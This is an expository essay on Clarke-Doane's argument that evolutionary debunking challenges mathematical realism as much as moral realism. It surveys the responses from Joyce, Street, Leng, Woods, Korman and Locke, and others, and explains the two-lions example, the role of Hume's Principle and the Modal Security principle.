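# Clarke-Doane's parity argument: does evolutionary debunking threaten mathematics as much as morality?

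## Before 2012: evolutionary debunking and the exemption for mathematics

The premise of an evolutionary debunking argument is that natural selection explains why we hold certain beliefs whether or not they are true, and the conclusion is that we are no longer justified in holding them. Philosophers have mostly aimed such arguments at morality. People nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Natural selection explains fairly easily why we would think so, and the explanation seems to work just as well if there are no moral facts. There is also some evidence that humans evolved an inborn faculty for simple arithmetic, yet hardly anyone concludes that we should stop believing that 1 + 1 = 2. In *Morality and Mathematics* (2012), Justin Clarke-Doane argued that this difference in treatment is a mistake. He claimed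 that if the evolutionary origin of our moral beliefs is a problem for realists about morality, then the origin of our mathematical beliefs is an equal problem for realists about mathematics. This conditional claim leaves open whether both kinds of realism survive or both fail.

### What a realist holds

Realism, as Clarke-Doane defines it in *Debunking Arguments*, bundles four claims together, and each of them has opponents in both fields.

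1. **Claims in the area are true or false.** Non-cognitivists deny this about morality. On their view "stealing is wrong" voices disapproval or issues a command, and is no more true or false than a groan. Formalists deny it about mathematics, which they regard as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Maddy (1990) describes mathematicians who take numbers to be perfectly real until someone asks how they know about them, and who then retreat to formalism.
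2. **Some substantive claims are true.** Error theorists accept that the claims aim at truth and think that they miss. J. L. Mackie held this view about morality, and Hartry Field holds it about mathematics. The word "substantive" is there to exclude cheap truths. If there are no numbers, "every number is even" comes out true, because nothing exists to be an exception (and so does "every number is odd"). A realist needs something stronger, such as that 7 is prime.
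3. **Their truth does not depend on human minds or language.** Moral constructivists disagree: for them, what a person has reason to do depends on what she would judge after working her own judgments into a consistent whole. The intuitionists in mathematics, who follow L. E. J. Brouwer, hold that numbers are constructions of the mathematician's mind.
4. **All this holds when we read the claims literally.** Some moral relativists take "stealing is wrong" to be short for "stealing is wrong according to our code". If-thenists do something similar with arithmetic, reading "7 is prime" as "if the axioms of arithmetic hold, then 7 is prime". Both can go on calling the ordinary sentences true without believing in the facts that a realist believes in.

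### The debunking argument

Several philosophers contributed to the argument against moral realism, and they do not all state it in the same way. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection, along with upbringing and culture, explains why we have the moral beliefs we have.
2. Nothing in that explanation requires those beliefs to be true.
3. So if the moral truths are independent of us, it would be a coincidence if our beliefs matched them.
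4. If we learn that a belief could be true only by coincidence, we are no longer justified in holding it.
5. So if moral realism is correct, our moral beliefs are unjustified.

The idea that moral beliefs can be explained without moral truths is older than the interest in evolution. Gilbert Harman, in *Ethics and observation* (1977), imagined rounding a corner and seeing some children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. You see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman compared this with a physicist who sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by. It is reasonable to explain her thought by supposing that a proton caused the trail. If her training and expectations could explain the thought equally well on their own, it would be no evidence of a proton. Harman argued that your moral upbringing and the sight of the burning cat completely explain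 your reaction, whether or not the act really is wrong.

He considered the awkward case in which the children burn the cat *because* it is wrong. Even then, he thought, what moves them is their belief that it is wrong, and the wrongness itself does no work. Harman did not infer that there are no moral facts, only that we have to take that possibility seriously. Clarke-Doane regards his thesis as fairly uncontroversial, since whatever the right explanation of our moral beliefs turns out to be, it will probably be neutral about their truth. (Nicholas Sturgeon is among those who dispute this.)

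Richard Joyce used a thought experiment about pills in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) to explain why a neutral explanation should undermine a belief. Sinclair examines it in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Suppose that one pill makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo and another makes them believe that he lost. You have long believed that he lost, and then you discover that somebody once slipped you the second pill. Joyce thinks that this should shake your confidence in the belief, which seems right, at least if you have no other evidence about the battle.

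Napoleon did lose, so the belief in the example is true, but you should still give it up. Undermining a belief is different from showing it to be false. An eyewitness report of a French victory would be evidence against your belief, or *rebut* it. The discovery about the pill only removes your reason for holding the belief, and is not evidence about who won. Debunkers like Joyce claim to undermine moral beliefs. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, their conclusion is skepticism, the view that we cannot know the moral truths even if there are some, rather than nihilism, the view that there are none.

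The pill is an imperfect model of evolution, because natural selection did not give us our opinions one by one. Joyce thinks we inherited a general capacity for moral judgment, which spread because it helped sustain cooperation. He therefore adds a second pill, which disposes you to form beliefs about Napoleon, while random triggers in your surroundings determine which beliefs you form. He says these beliefs are no better justified than those from the first pill.

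Sinclair is not persuaded that moral beliefs are in the same position. Suppose I judge that Jones's torturing someone is wrong, partly because it causes unwanted agony. One can explain my judgment by citing the agony and my evolved moral capacity, without mentioning wrongness. But if the wrongness of the act depends on the agony, my judgment still responds to what makes the act wrong. This reply assumes a moral claim about agony, and a debunker will object to that. Sinclair thinks the assumption is fair because the debunker is trying to prove a conclusion, and a single possible case is enough to show that it does not follow. The same reply is not available for beliefs about Napoleon produced by random triggers that have nothing to do with him.

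### Street and the coincidence

Joyce's pill illustrates the idea that a bad origin can undermine a belief. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street tried to show what a realist could say about the origin of our values, and why each answer is bad. Her target is wider than morality. It includes every claim about what we have reason to do that is supposed to be true independently of our evaluative attitudes.

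Street begins with what people value. We tend to think that the survival of our children matters, that we should repay help, and that someone who harms us on purpose deserves to be shunned or punished. Biologists can explain these tendencies by kin selection (helping relatives spreads shared genes) and reciprocal altruism (helping others benefits the helper when they return the favor). Creatures with the opposite values would have attacked their offspring and rewarded their enemies, and would not have lasted. In Street's account, selection shaped our full moral judgments only indirectly. It shaped cruder tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, and those tendencies then shaped the judgments. She suggests that if we had evolved more like social insects, we might care overwhelmingly about the community and hardly at all about our own survival.

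Suppose the realist says that these pressures have no relation to the independent truths about value. Street compares holding values shaped by evolution to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. The realist can reply that people have also spent a very long time reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street answers that reflection always tests some value judgments against others, so if evolution has distorted most of them, we are using distorted judgments to correct other distorted judgments.

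The realist can say instead that the pressures did track the truth, because our ancestors benefited from grasping what they had reason to do, and selection favored those who could, much as it favored fast cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. On her alternative, the judgment that we should help those who have helped us works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. Both link a situation to a useful response, and the judgment is useful whether or not it is true. This account is simpler because it doesn't need independent truths, and Street also thinks it is clearer and explains more about why we value these things in particular.

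Street argued again in 2008 that the realist has to believe in an enormous coincidence, in which evolutionary pressures just happened to lead us to the true values. Clarke-Doane quotes the passage in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* (2015). He points out that the argument also assumes that a match between our beliefs and the facts can be more than a coincidence only if the truth of the beliefs is part of what explains why we hold them.

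Joyce concludes from the argument that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Street finds complete skepticism about value too implausible, so she rejects the realism that leads to it. She holds that values depend on our attitudes, which leaves no coincidence to explain. Clarke-Doane doubts that this is the natural conclusion. If a man tells us about a new species of bird and we then learn that he is a pathological liar, we stop believing in the bird rather than deciding that facts about birds depend on what we think of them.

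### The puzzle about numbers

Clarke-Doane traces the principle that coincidence undermines belief to Field, who was writing about mathematics, not ethics. Philosophers of mathematics had been worrying about a similar problem for decades.

Paul Benacerraf gave the problem its modern form in *Mathematical Truth* (1973). Read literally, "7 is prime" is about an object, the number 7, which has no location and causes nothing. Benacerraf assumed that to know about a thing we must stand in some causal relation to it, as we do when light from a tree reaches our eyes. We have no such relation to the number 7, so a literal reading of mathematics seems to make mathematical knowledge impossible. Theories that make this knowledge easy to understand tend to give up the literal reading.

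One way out is to reject the causal theory of knowledge, as most philosophers now do. I can know that the sun will rise tomorrow even though tomorrow's sunrise has not caused my belief. But Field's version of the problem, which Clarke-Doane discusses under the name "reliability challenge", survives this move because it needs no theory of knowledge. Realists think that mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, which means that these beliefs match the facts about objects that have no effect on anyone, over a huge range of cases. That match calls for an explanation. If somebody kept guessing correctly what was inside sealed boxes, we would want to know how she did it. Field argued that it is hard to explain our mathematical beliefs without making their truth a huge coincidence, and that a belief is undermined if its truth would appear to be one.

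The demand to explain our reliability about mathematics is separate from the demand to justify it. We might have excellent grounds for believing the axioms of arithmetic and still have no idea how we came to be reliable about them. Field himself is not a realist. In *Moral Epistemology* (2014), Clarke-Doane describes him as an error theorist, who thinks there are no numbers for mathematical claims to be true of.

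### Why Joyce needed arithmetic to be safe

Most debunkers of morality did not worry about mathematics, even though Field's complaint about numbers is close to Street's complaint about values. Clarke-Doane names Roger Crisp, Allan Gibbard, Joyce, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Ernest Sosa and Street as philosophers who held that the evolutionary argument does not work equally well against mathematical beliefs. Street's place on that list is doubtful, because in the note he cites, she exempts beliefs about fires, predators and cliffs but does not mention numbers.

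But her reasoning about cliffs shows what an exemption needs. Believing that there was a cliff in front of them helped our ancestors because there was one, and they could fall off it. The best explanation of the belief's usefulness includes the cliff, so selection for useful beliefs about cliffs was also selection for true ones. To exempt mathematics in the same way, a debunker has to make a similar claim about numbers. Crisp made roughly this claim in 2006. He said that mathematical practices developed as they did because that is how things are, whereas creatures with different motivations might well have ended up with a different morality. Clarke-Doane quotes the passage in his *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024).

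Joyce explicitly compared moral beliefs with arithmetic. He accepted that there is evidence of an evolutionary origin for simple arithmetic too, so he could not argue that our moral beliefs are unjustified merely because natural selection gave them to us. He asked instead whether we have to assume that a belief is true in order to explain how it evolved. He thought that we don't have to for moral beliefs, but Clarke-Doane quotes him as saying that we have "no grasp" of how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped anyone to reproduce unless we assume that it is true. This is plausible at first sight, since an ancestor who often miscounted predators would presumably have left few descendants.

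Joyce also wrote in a footnote that if an argument against moral beliefs would, by the same logic, show that it is unjustified to believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that would count as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a refutation of the argument by the absurdity of what it implies. We are much more certain that 1 + 1 = 2 than of any philosophical premise about evolution and justification, so if they conflict, we have to reject the premise.

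This rule is sensible, but it made Joyce's argument depend on the exemption for arithmetic. If we could explain why it was useful to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 without assuming that it is true, arithmetic would be in the same position as morality, and by Joyce's own rule the case against morality would fail. To avoid this, he would have to find another relevant difference between the two, or withdraw the footnote and accept that we are not justified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2.

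Street's position depended less on exempting mathematics. She already thinks that her dilemma can be extended from reasons for action to reasons for belief, and if it also covered numbers, she could in principle become an antirealist about those too. Many philosophers would find antirealism about numbers hard to accept. Clarke-Doane observes that naturalists, who believe in the world as science describes it, commonly accept mathematical realism and reject moral realism. To hold both views, a naturalist who rejects moral realism on evolutionary grounds needs those grounds not to count against mathematical realism as well. Joyce thought they did not, because nobody could explain the usefulness of believing that 1 + 1 = 2 without supposing that 1 + 1 really is 2.

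## The 2012 argument and the first objection to it

Clarke-Doane's 2012 paper in *Ethics* gives the explanation that Joyce thought nobody could provide. *The Philosopher's Annual* (Volume XXXII) includes it among the ten philosophy articles its editors consider the best of 2012. They credit Clarke-Doane with making the evolutionary challenge much clearer and extending it to mathematics. The clarification has to come first, because it is not obvious what debunkers mean when they say that natural selection did not favor true moral beliefs.

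### If the truths had been different

Clarke-Doane took this as a claim about what would have happened if the moral truths had been different. Bogardus (2016) quotes the passage in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*. If selection had favored our moral beliefs because they were true, then with different moral truths, our ancestors would have benefited from holding different beliefs, and we would have inherited those instead. To say that selection did not favor true moral beliefs is to deny that our beliefs would have changed in this way. Debunkers usually go a little further and say that our beliefs would have stayed the same, since the same pressures would have acted on our ancestors whatever the moral truths were.

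Epistemologists call a belief *sensitive* if the person would not have held it had it been false. Bogardus gives the example of a woman who checks her office thermometer and concludes that it is 70 degrees. Had it been colder, the thermometer would have shown a lower temperature and she would have believed something else. He contrasts this with the philosopher Guy Kahane's example of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does. She may be right that he behaved admirably today, but she would have thought so even if he hadn't. The charge against moral realists is that, if they are right about what moral truths are, everyone's moral beliefs are insensitive in the same way.

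This charge is difficult to make against our basic moral beliefs. Some moral truths could easily have been different. If Jones had spent yesterday gardening instead of torturing someone, he would have done nothing wrong, and we would not think that he had, so our belief about him is sensitive. The debunker therefore has to target more basic truths, which link moral facts to ordinary ones, such as that it is wrong to cause agony for fun. Moral realists typically hold that these truths are metaphysically necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. On the standard theory of "if ... had been" statements, any such statement with an impossible "if" part is trivially true. So it is trivially true that if causing agony for fun had been fine, we would have thought it fine, and our basic moral beliefs count as sensitive no matter how we formed them.

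Clarke-Doane answered that "had the moral truths been different" should mean *conceivably* different. Most philosophers think that water could not have been anything other than H₂O, but someone who knows what "water" means can still suppose that the chemists got it wrong and work out what would follow. Similarly, a utilitarian and a Kantian can disagree about whether it is ever right to kill one person to save five. If there is a necessary truth about this, one of them believes something impossible, but we understand both. We can suppose that either is right and ask what natural selection would then have led us to believe.

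Some philosophers doubt that we can sensibly judge what would be the case if something impossible were true. Bogardus thinks we do it all the time. For example, if you were the number two, you would plainly be even, and he says that a theory that can't give this answer has a problem of its own. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, also defends the appeal to what is conceivable. He argues that our moral intuitions are the same in every conceivable world with the same natural facts as ours but different moral facts, and concludes that moral truth played no causal role in producing those intuitions.

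Bogardus finds a gap elsewhere. The evolutionary story cannot show that our moral beliefs are insensitive unless all of them depend on some feeling, gut reaction or similar mental state that evolution supplied. A rationalist, who thinks that we can simply see that rape is wrong without consulting a feeling, does not have to agree that they do. But this gap is little help to someone who wants to debunk morality but not mathematics, because anyone who believes in rational insight is likely to think that we have it into simple arithmetic too. The debunker would then need a reason to allow it in one case and not the other.

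### Two lions

In *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle*, Leng quotes the central example from Clarke-Doane's paper. Exactly one lion is behind bush A, exactly one is behind bush B, and no lion is behind both. One of our ancestors, P, believes that 1 + 1 = 2, concludes that there are two lions behind the bushes, and keeps away. Another, Q, believes that 1 + 1 = 0 and concludes that there are none, and the lions eat him. It may seem that P survived because 1 + 1 really is 2.

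Clarke-Doane thinks that this runs together two truths. The first is the arithmetical one:

1 + 1 = 2

Read literally, this is about numbers. It is true if the plus function, applied to 1 and 1, gives 2. The second truth is about lions: if there is exactly one lion behind bush A and exactly one behind bush B, and no lion is behind both, then there are exactly two lions behind A or B. It contains the words "one" and "two", but first-order logic can do without them. Let Ax mean that x is a lion behind bush A, and Bx that x is a lion behind bush B. The whole sentence is then:

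[∃x(Ax ∧ ∀z(Az → z = x)) ∧ ∃x(Bx ∧ ∀z(Bz → z = x)) ∧ ¬∃x(Ax ∧ Bx)] → ∃x∃y[(Ax ∨ Bx) ∧ (Ay ∨ By) ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z((Az ∨ Bz) → (z = x ∨ z = y))]

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". "Exactly one lion behind A" becomes "there is a lion behind A, and every lion behind A is that lion". "Exactly two lions behind A" becomes "there is a lion behind A and another lion behind A, and every lion behind A is one of them". Neither paraphrase refers to the number 1 or the number 2.

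The two truths also have different implications. If "1 + 1 = 2" is literally true, then there is at least one number. The lion sentence doesn't imply that there are numbers, or even that there are lions, since in a world without lions its "if" part is false and the whole sentence is trivially true. Hartry Field, who thinks there are no numbers, can consistently accept the lion sentence. Realists read arithmetic literally, so they can't reply that "1 + 1 = 2" is just a short way of stating truths like the one about lions. Anyone who gives that reply has no further need to believe in numbers, and so isn't someone Clarke-Doane is challenging.

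P escaped because of the truth about lions. Now suppose that 1 + 1 really was 0, but logic and the lions stayed the same. Q would be right about numbers but would still walk over to the bushes and get eaten, while P would be wrong and survive to have children who shared his mistake. We would have evolved to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 whether or not it was true, which is what debunkers say about our belief that we should return favors.

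The logical version gets longer quickly as the sums get larger. To state that there are exactly three lions, you need to state that the first is not the second, the first is not the third, and the second is not the third. In general, stating "exactly n" this way takes n(n − 1)/2 such statements of non-identity. For 5 + 7 = 12, you need 10 statements for the five lions behind one bush, 21 for the seven behind the other, and 66 for all twelve.

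None of our ancestors had a sentence like this in mind, but the explanation does not require that they did. The number of lions matters to someone who miscounts them, whether or not he could state the logical facts. The length of the sentence may even help explain why believing in numbers is useful, since "12" is shorthand for a great many clauses. This shorthand would be just as useful if numbers did not exist.

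Natural selection may not have given us beliefs about numbers. In *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* (2016), Clarke-Doane remarks that evolution most clearly suggests that we would have beliefs about the quantities and shapes of things around us. It seems less inevitable to him that we would also believe in pure mathematics. If he is right, selection gave our ancestors true beliefs about how many lions there were, and some of their descendants later came to believe in abstract objects called numbers. This would be a problem for Joyce, who needed selection to have favored the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 because it was true. On this account, selection may not have favored that belief at all.

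### Can anyone conceive that 1 + 1 = 0?

Clarke-Doane's reading of the challenge requires that we can conceive of the facts about numbers being different. Many people who can imagine that it is fine to break promises cannot imagine 1 + 1 being 0. If supposing this makes no sense, then neither does the story about P and Q with different arithmetic, and mathematics does differ from morality.

The quick answer is that some philosophers believe there are no numbers, so they must think that "1 + 1 = 2", read literally, is false. Clarke-Doane did not want to depend on their view. As Leng explains, a realist may deny that it makes sense to suppose there are no numbers, and the challenge is stronger if it works against someone who assumes there are some mathematical facts.

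Clarke-Doane used disagreement instead. People who fully understand moral words have disagreed about a great many moral claims, and often both sides think there are moral truths to disagree about. He took this as evidence that we can conceive of such a claim being true and can also conceive of it being false. He pointed out that mathematicians have disagreed too, about which axioms to accept for set theory and even about whether every natural number has a successor, the next number after it.

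Set theory provides clear cases. According to the Continuum Hypothesis, no collection is larger than the collection of natural numbers but smaller than the collection of points on a line. Clarke-Doane says in the 2016 paper that realists typically endorse neither the hypothesis nor its negation. These realists understand the hypothesis and can easily suppose that it is true or that it is false. Leng discusses the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who denies that every integer has a successor and thinks that anything infinite is meaningless. Zeilberger calls himself a platonist and believes that finite integers exist independently of human beings, so his disagreement with other mathematicians is not about whether numbers exist.

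Leng does not think any of this makes it conceivable that 1 + 1 = 0. She appeals to Hume's Principle, on which the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when you can pair off the Fs with the Gs and have none left over. In her view, anything that failed to obey this principle would not count as a number. Given the principle and the usual definitions of 1, 2 and plus, the fact that one lion and another lion make two lions implies that 1 + 1 = 2. To conceive that 1 + 1 = 0, we would have to conceive that one lion and another lion make no lions, and in that case P would have gained nothing by believing that they make two.

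Zeilberger is a problem for this argument, because Hume's Principle in its full form implies that every number has a successor. The principle lets us count the numbers themselves, and since there are n + 1 numbers from 0 to n, there must be a number n + 1. If Zeilberger understands what a number is, the full principle can't be part of what "number" means. Leng therefore relies on a weaker version, which covers only things we can describe without the notion "the number of". This version does not imply that the numbers go on forever, but it covers lions, which is enough for 1 + 1 = 2.

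Leng seems to be right about small sums. Clarke-Doane cites disputes about infinite collections and about whether the numbers come to an end, and it would be odd to infer from these that 1 + 1 might conceivably be 0. He could fall back on the possibility that there are no numbers, since "anything that counts as a number obeys Hume's Principle" leaves open whether anything counts as a number. But he had hoped to make his argument without relying on that possibility. His argument is more secure for set theory, which Leng leaves aside, because two mathematicians can agree on every fact about lions and still disagree about the Continuum Hypothesis.

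Leng argues that morality has a comparable principle, so even where her argument succeeds, she does not use it to exempt mathematics alone. The principle, which she takes to be part of our concept of morality, is that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some natural respect. She thinks that this, too, makes it harder to conceive of different moral facts while our natural history stays the same. But the comparison is looser than she needs, because the moral principle does not determine which natural facts go with which moral ones, whereas Hume's Principle does determine which number goes with which collection of lions.

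### What the paper concludes

The paper's conclusion is the conditional claim about moral and mathematical realism. Clarke-Doane says this claim puts pressure on anyone who rejects moral realism because of the evolutionary challenge. It doesn't affect someone who rejects moral realism for other reasons, such as thinking that moral properties would be too strange to fit into the natural world, unless someone shows that those reasons also apply to numbers.

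Philosophers who are sure that the challenge refutes moral realism can give up mathematical realism too. Those who are sure that numbers exist can instead conclude that the challenge is faulty. That would remove one objection to moral realism without providing any evidence for it.

In 2012 Clarke-Doane presented the challenge as a new one for mathematical realists, with no simple relation to Benacerraf's. Benacerraf had worried that numbers have no effects on us, while the 2012 argument is about what we would have believed if the truths had been different. By 2016, however, Clarke-Doane described evolutionary debunking arguments as essentially restatements of Benacerraf's problem.

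### Is a truth about lions general enough?

The blog PEA Soup hosted a discussion of the paper in 2012. It opened with comments by Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, according to *Philosophers' Carnival 140* (2012), a roundup of philosophy blogs. Clarke-Doane had listed Sinnott-Armstrong among the philosophers who exempted mathematics from the evolutionary argument.

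They objected that a truth about lions explains too little, because it accounts only for P's escape from the bushes. Believing that 1 + 1 = 2 would also have helped our ancestors with cliffs, berries and missing children, which a fact about lions can't explain. The obvious way to cover all these cases is to cite the fact that 1 + 1 = 2. If a full explanation of the belief has to cite that fact, the explanation implies that the belief is true, just as Joyce said. Moral beliefs seem to be different, since the general explanation of why it helped our ancestors to believe that one should return favors does not imply that one should.

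In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane considers the objection and suggests several ways to make the explanation general without mentioning numbers. One is to use second-order logic, which allows generalizations about properties as well as individual things. We can then state a single truth: for any properties F, G and H, if exactly one F is G, exactly one F is H and nothing is both G and H, then exactly two Fs are G or H. The original case is an instance of this, where F is being a lion, G is being behind bush A and H is being behind bush B, and the same truth covers berries. But Clarke-Doane admits that many philosophers find our knowledge of second-order logic about as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic.

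He also suggests using a schema, a template with blanks in place of F, G and H. Every way of filling in the blanks gives a truth of first-order logic. The template itself is neither true nor false, so there is no extra truth to know. Finally, he suggests using principles about parts and wholes, but does not say which ones.

The schema looks the most promising of these. Selection happens on particular occasions, as when one creature miscounts lions and another miscounts her children. On each occasion, some first-order truth explains what went wrong. Once we have explained each of them, it is not obvious that the general advantage of believing that 1 + 1 = 2 still needs explaining. Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that a long list of separate explanations misses what the cases have in common, and scientists usually prefer an explanation that unifies its cases. Whether we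 should demand one here depends on what we want from explanations in general, which neither side can settle by looking at arithmetic.

Their objection doesn't affect the claim that we would have believed that 1 + 1 = 2 even if it had been false. If 1 + 1 were 0 and first-order logic were unchanged, those who believed that 1 + 1 = 2 would still have done better with the lions, the berries and the children. The objection relies instead on Joyce's test of whether the explanation of a belief implies that the belief is true.

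Clarke-Doane's other answer is that passing Joyce's test would not show that our mathematical beliefs are reliable. Every statement implies every truth of logic, so any explanation of why you believe a truth of logic implies that your belief is true. Suppose a falling branch hits a man on the head, and he wakes up convinced of a very long logical formula that happens to be true. The statement that a branch hit him implies the formula, so his belief passes the test even though he is right purely by luck.

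Clarke-Doane thinks that the test appeals to people because they confuse justifying a belief with explaining its reliability. If we had good evidence for an evolutionary explanation that implied that 1 + 1 = 2, we would arguably have evidence that 1 + 1 = 2. This is a respectable way to justify mathematics, even for an empiricist, who thinks that all our evidence comes from experience. It would also give mathematics an advantage over morality, because, as Harman noticed, scientists constantly use mathematics to explain what they observe but never seem to need moral principles for this. *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* argues that philosophers have misunderstood why this contrast matters because they have confused the same two challenges.

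Evidence that 1 + 1 = 2 does not answer Field's question of how our beliefs about numbers come to match the facts. Even if Joyce was right that we can't explain our belief that 1 + 1 = 2 without assuming its truth, the match could still be a mystery. So he had not shown that mathematical realists can explain why we are reliable about mathematics, and debunkers were demanding the same kind of explanation from moral realists about morality.

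## 2014 to 2025: attempts to separate mathematics from morality

After 2012, Clarke-Doane came to doubt that the evolutionary challenge defeats either kind of realism. He found nothing in the evolutionary explanation of our moral or mathematical beliefs that should make us give them up. Other philosophers instead attacked the conditional claim by looking for something that mathematics has and morality lacks.

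### Modal Security

Learning that you have taken Joyce's pill makes it unreasonable to go on believing that Napoleon lost, although it is no evidence that he won. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) suggest that information can undermine a belief in this way only by showing that the belief lacks some feature that matters for knowledge. They count sensitivity and safety among the most important of these features.

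Clarke-Doane and Baras say that to test whether a belief is sensitive, we have to ask what the person would have believed by the same method if the belief had been false. They use an example from Robert Nozick to show why. A grandmother sees her grandson and judges that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. But she would then have been relying on their word instead of her eyes, so her belief is sensitive by the method she actually used.

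A safe belief is one that could not easily have been false, but the test must also cover beliefs that the same method would produce about similar questions. Suppose someone calculates tips by a faulty rule that happens to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. She could not easily have gone wrong about that bill, because the rule gives the same answer every time. Her belief is still unsafe, because the rule would have misled her about similar bills.

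Modal Security is the principle that information undermines all our beliefs of a kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. The principle fits familiar cases of undermining. If a pill unpredictably produces either the belief that Napoleon won or the belief that he lost, anyone who took it could easily have ended up with the opposite belief, so their belief is unsafe. If you learn that people tend to overrate their own driving, you have reason to think you would consider yourself a good driver even if you were a bad one, which would make your belief insensitive.

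Clarke-Doane argued that the evolutionary explanation of morality gives us neither kind of reason. Our basic moral beliefs trivially pass the test of sensitivity because, if they are true, they could not have been false. In 2012 he had avoided this result by asking about conceivable differences in the moral truths, but he now held that insensitivity of this kind is too common to undermine a belief. If atoms arranged in the shape of a chair had failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed that they did, and nobody concludes from this that we should stop believing in chairs.

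A belief is unsafe if the truth could easily have been different or if we could easily have believed something else. Necessary truths could not have been different. Debunkers often suggest that evolution was bound to give us the moral beliefs we have. If so, we could not easily have had others, and our moral beliefs are safe as long as they are true. The debunkers' explanation therefore helps the realist. The same defense works for 1 + 1 = 2, which is also a necessary truth and which creatures like us were arguably bound to believe.

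The debunkers Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong wrote in 2012 that cultural selection could easily have produced different moral systems. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that such an explanation would give us reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are safe. But the objection would then be about how easily we could have believed otherwise, not whether moral facts help explain our beliefs. Mathematicians, too, could probably have settled on different axioms for set theory. Clarke-Doane later held that the reliability challenge arises exactly to the extent that we could easily have had different beliefs.

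### Whether the principle stops a debunker

The defense assumes that basic moral truths are necessary and that we have mostly got them right. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue that a debunker need not grant this. Suppose Dan believes that promises create obligations. He thinks this could not have been false and that evolution would have led him to believe it in any case, so he concludes that his belief is safe. But his belief that it could not have been false is itself a moral belief. If the evolutionary explanation undermines Dan's moral beliefs, it also undermines his reason for thinking they are safe. A debunker can therefore agree that undermining information must always cast doubt on safety or sensitivity, and argue that the evolutionary explanation does so.

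Clarke-Doane could block this move by requiring positive evidence that the beliefs are unsafe or insensitive. Korman and Locke think this would ask too much. In a case they adapt from Clarke-Doane and Baras, Abe tells Wanda that worms are insects, and she believes him only because Ben vouches for him. Then someone she has every reason to trust tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda should stop believing what Abe said, although she has no evidence that Abe himself is unreliable.

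This seems right, and it means that Modal Security, in its plausible versions, does not protect moral realism. But it does not show that the evolutionary explanation undermines anything. A debunker still has to say why it matters that moral facts play no part in explaining moral beliefs. Korman and Locke think that a belief loses its justification when we learn that no suitable explanation connects it with the facts. *Debunking epistemic achievement and undermining defeat* (2022) argues instead that Modal Security is false if knowledge is an achievement that depends on intellectual virtue. Neither proposal obviously exempts mathematics. If numbers cause nothing, it is hard to see how facts about numbers could explain why anyone believes in them.

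### Woods: a doubt that removes its own grounds

Jack Woods (2018), in *Mathematics, Morality, and Self-Effacement*, accepts that neither moral nor mathematical facts cause our beliefs about them, and still finds a difference. He thinks that Clarke-Doane has misunderstood Harman's argument about the burning cat by treating it as a claim about reliability. On Woods's reading, it shifts the burden of proof:

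1. The best explanation of our moral beliefs does not involve their truth.
2. If the best explanation of some beliefs does not involve their truth, we need additional reasons to go on holding them.
3. So we ought not to go on holding our moral beliefs unless we have additional reasons.

If we replace "moral" with "mathematical", defending the first premise requires showing that an explanation without mathematical truths is better than its rivals. This comparison takes mathematics, because we may have to count the kinds of things each explanation requires to see which is simpler, and we also have to ask how probable each one is and weigh simplicity against other virtues. Anyone whom the argument persuaded to give up mathematics would therefore lose the grounds for its first premise, and with them the reason for giving up mathematics. Woods calls such an argument *self-effacing*, and he thinks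 that its being self-effacing is an additional reason to keep our mathematical beliefs.

We can judge that one explanation is simpler than another without any moral belief, so the debunking argument against morality does not undermine its own grounds. But it does need the principle that we ought to believe the best explanation. Woods concludes that some beliefs about what we ought to believe are as well protected from debunking as mathematics is. He adds that moral realists may find additional reasons of their own, but that it is up to them to provide those reasons.

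Woods also rejects Modal Security. He objects that safety and sensitivity are "almost entirely trivialized" for necessary truths, because philosophers designed these tests for beliefs about things that could have been otherwise. A person who believes a true theorem because of a fixed quirk of the brain would pass both tests, so it is hard to accept that passing them is all there is to being reliable.

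Woods offers a mathematical counterexample. Suppose powerful philosophical arguments persuade a mathematician that only constructive proofs count, which roughly means that a proof that something exists must show how to build it. She has proved many theorems in other ways. Woods thinks she should suspend belief in those theorems until she finds constructive proofs, although she has no reason to think her beliefs unsafe or insensitive. Clarke-Doane and Baras would probably disagree, judging by their similar case of a student who reads Descartes, decides that justified beliefs must be infallible, and stops believing that he has hands. They think his belief that he has hands was justified all along and he was merely wrong about justification.

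Woods's argument is meant to protect the mathematics we need to compare explanations. He says that we need at least some logic and arithmetic, and perhaps a good deal of analysis (the theory behind calculus) for probability. But first-order logic can replace simple arithmetic, as it did in the lion example. If logic were enough to compare explanations, a debunker could argue against numbers without relying on them, and Woods admits that his argument would then protect only logic. He doubts that first-order logic is enough for probability, and he thinks that any stronger logic might itself be mathematics. Even so, comparing explanations does not seem to require higher set theory.

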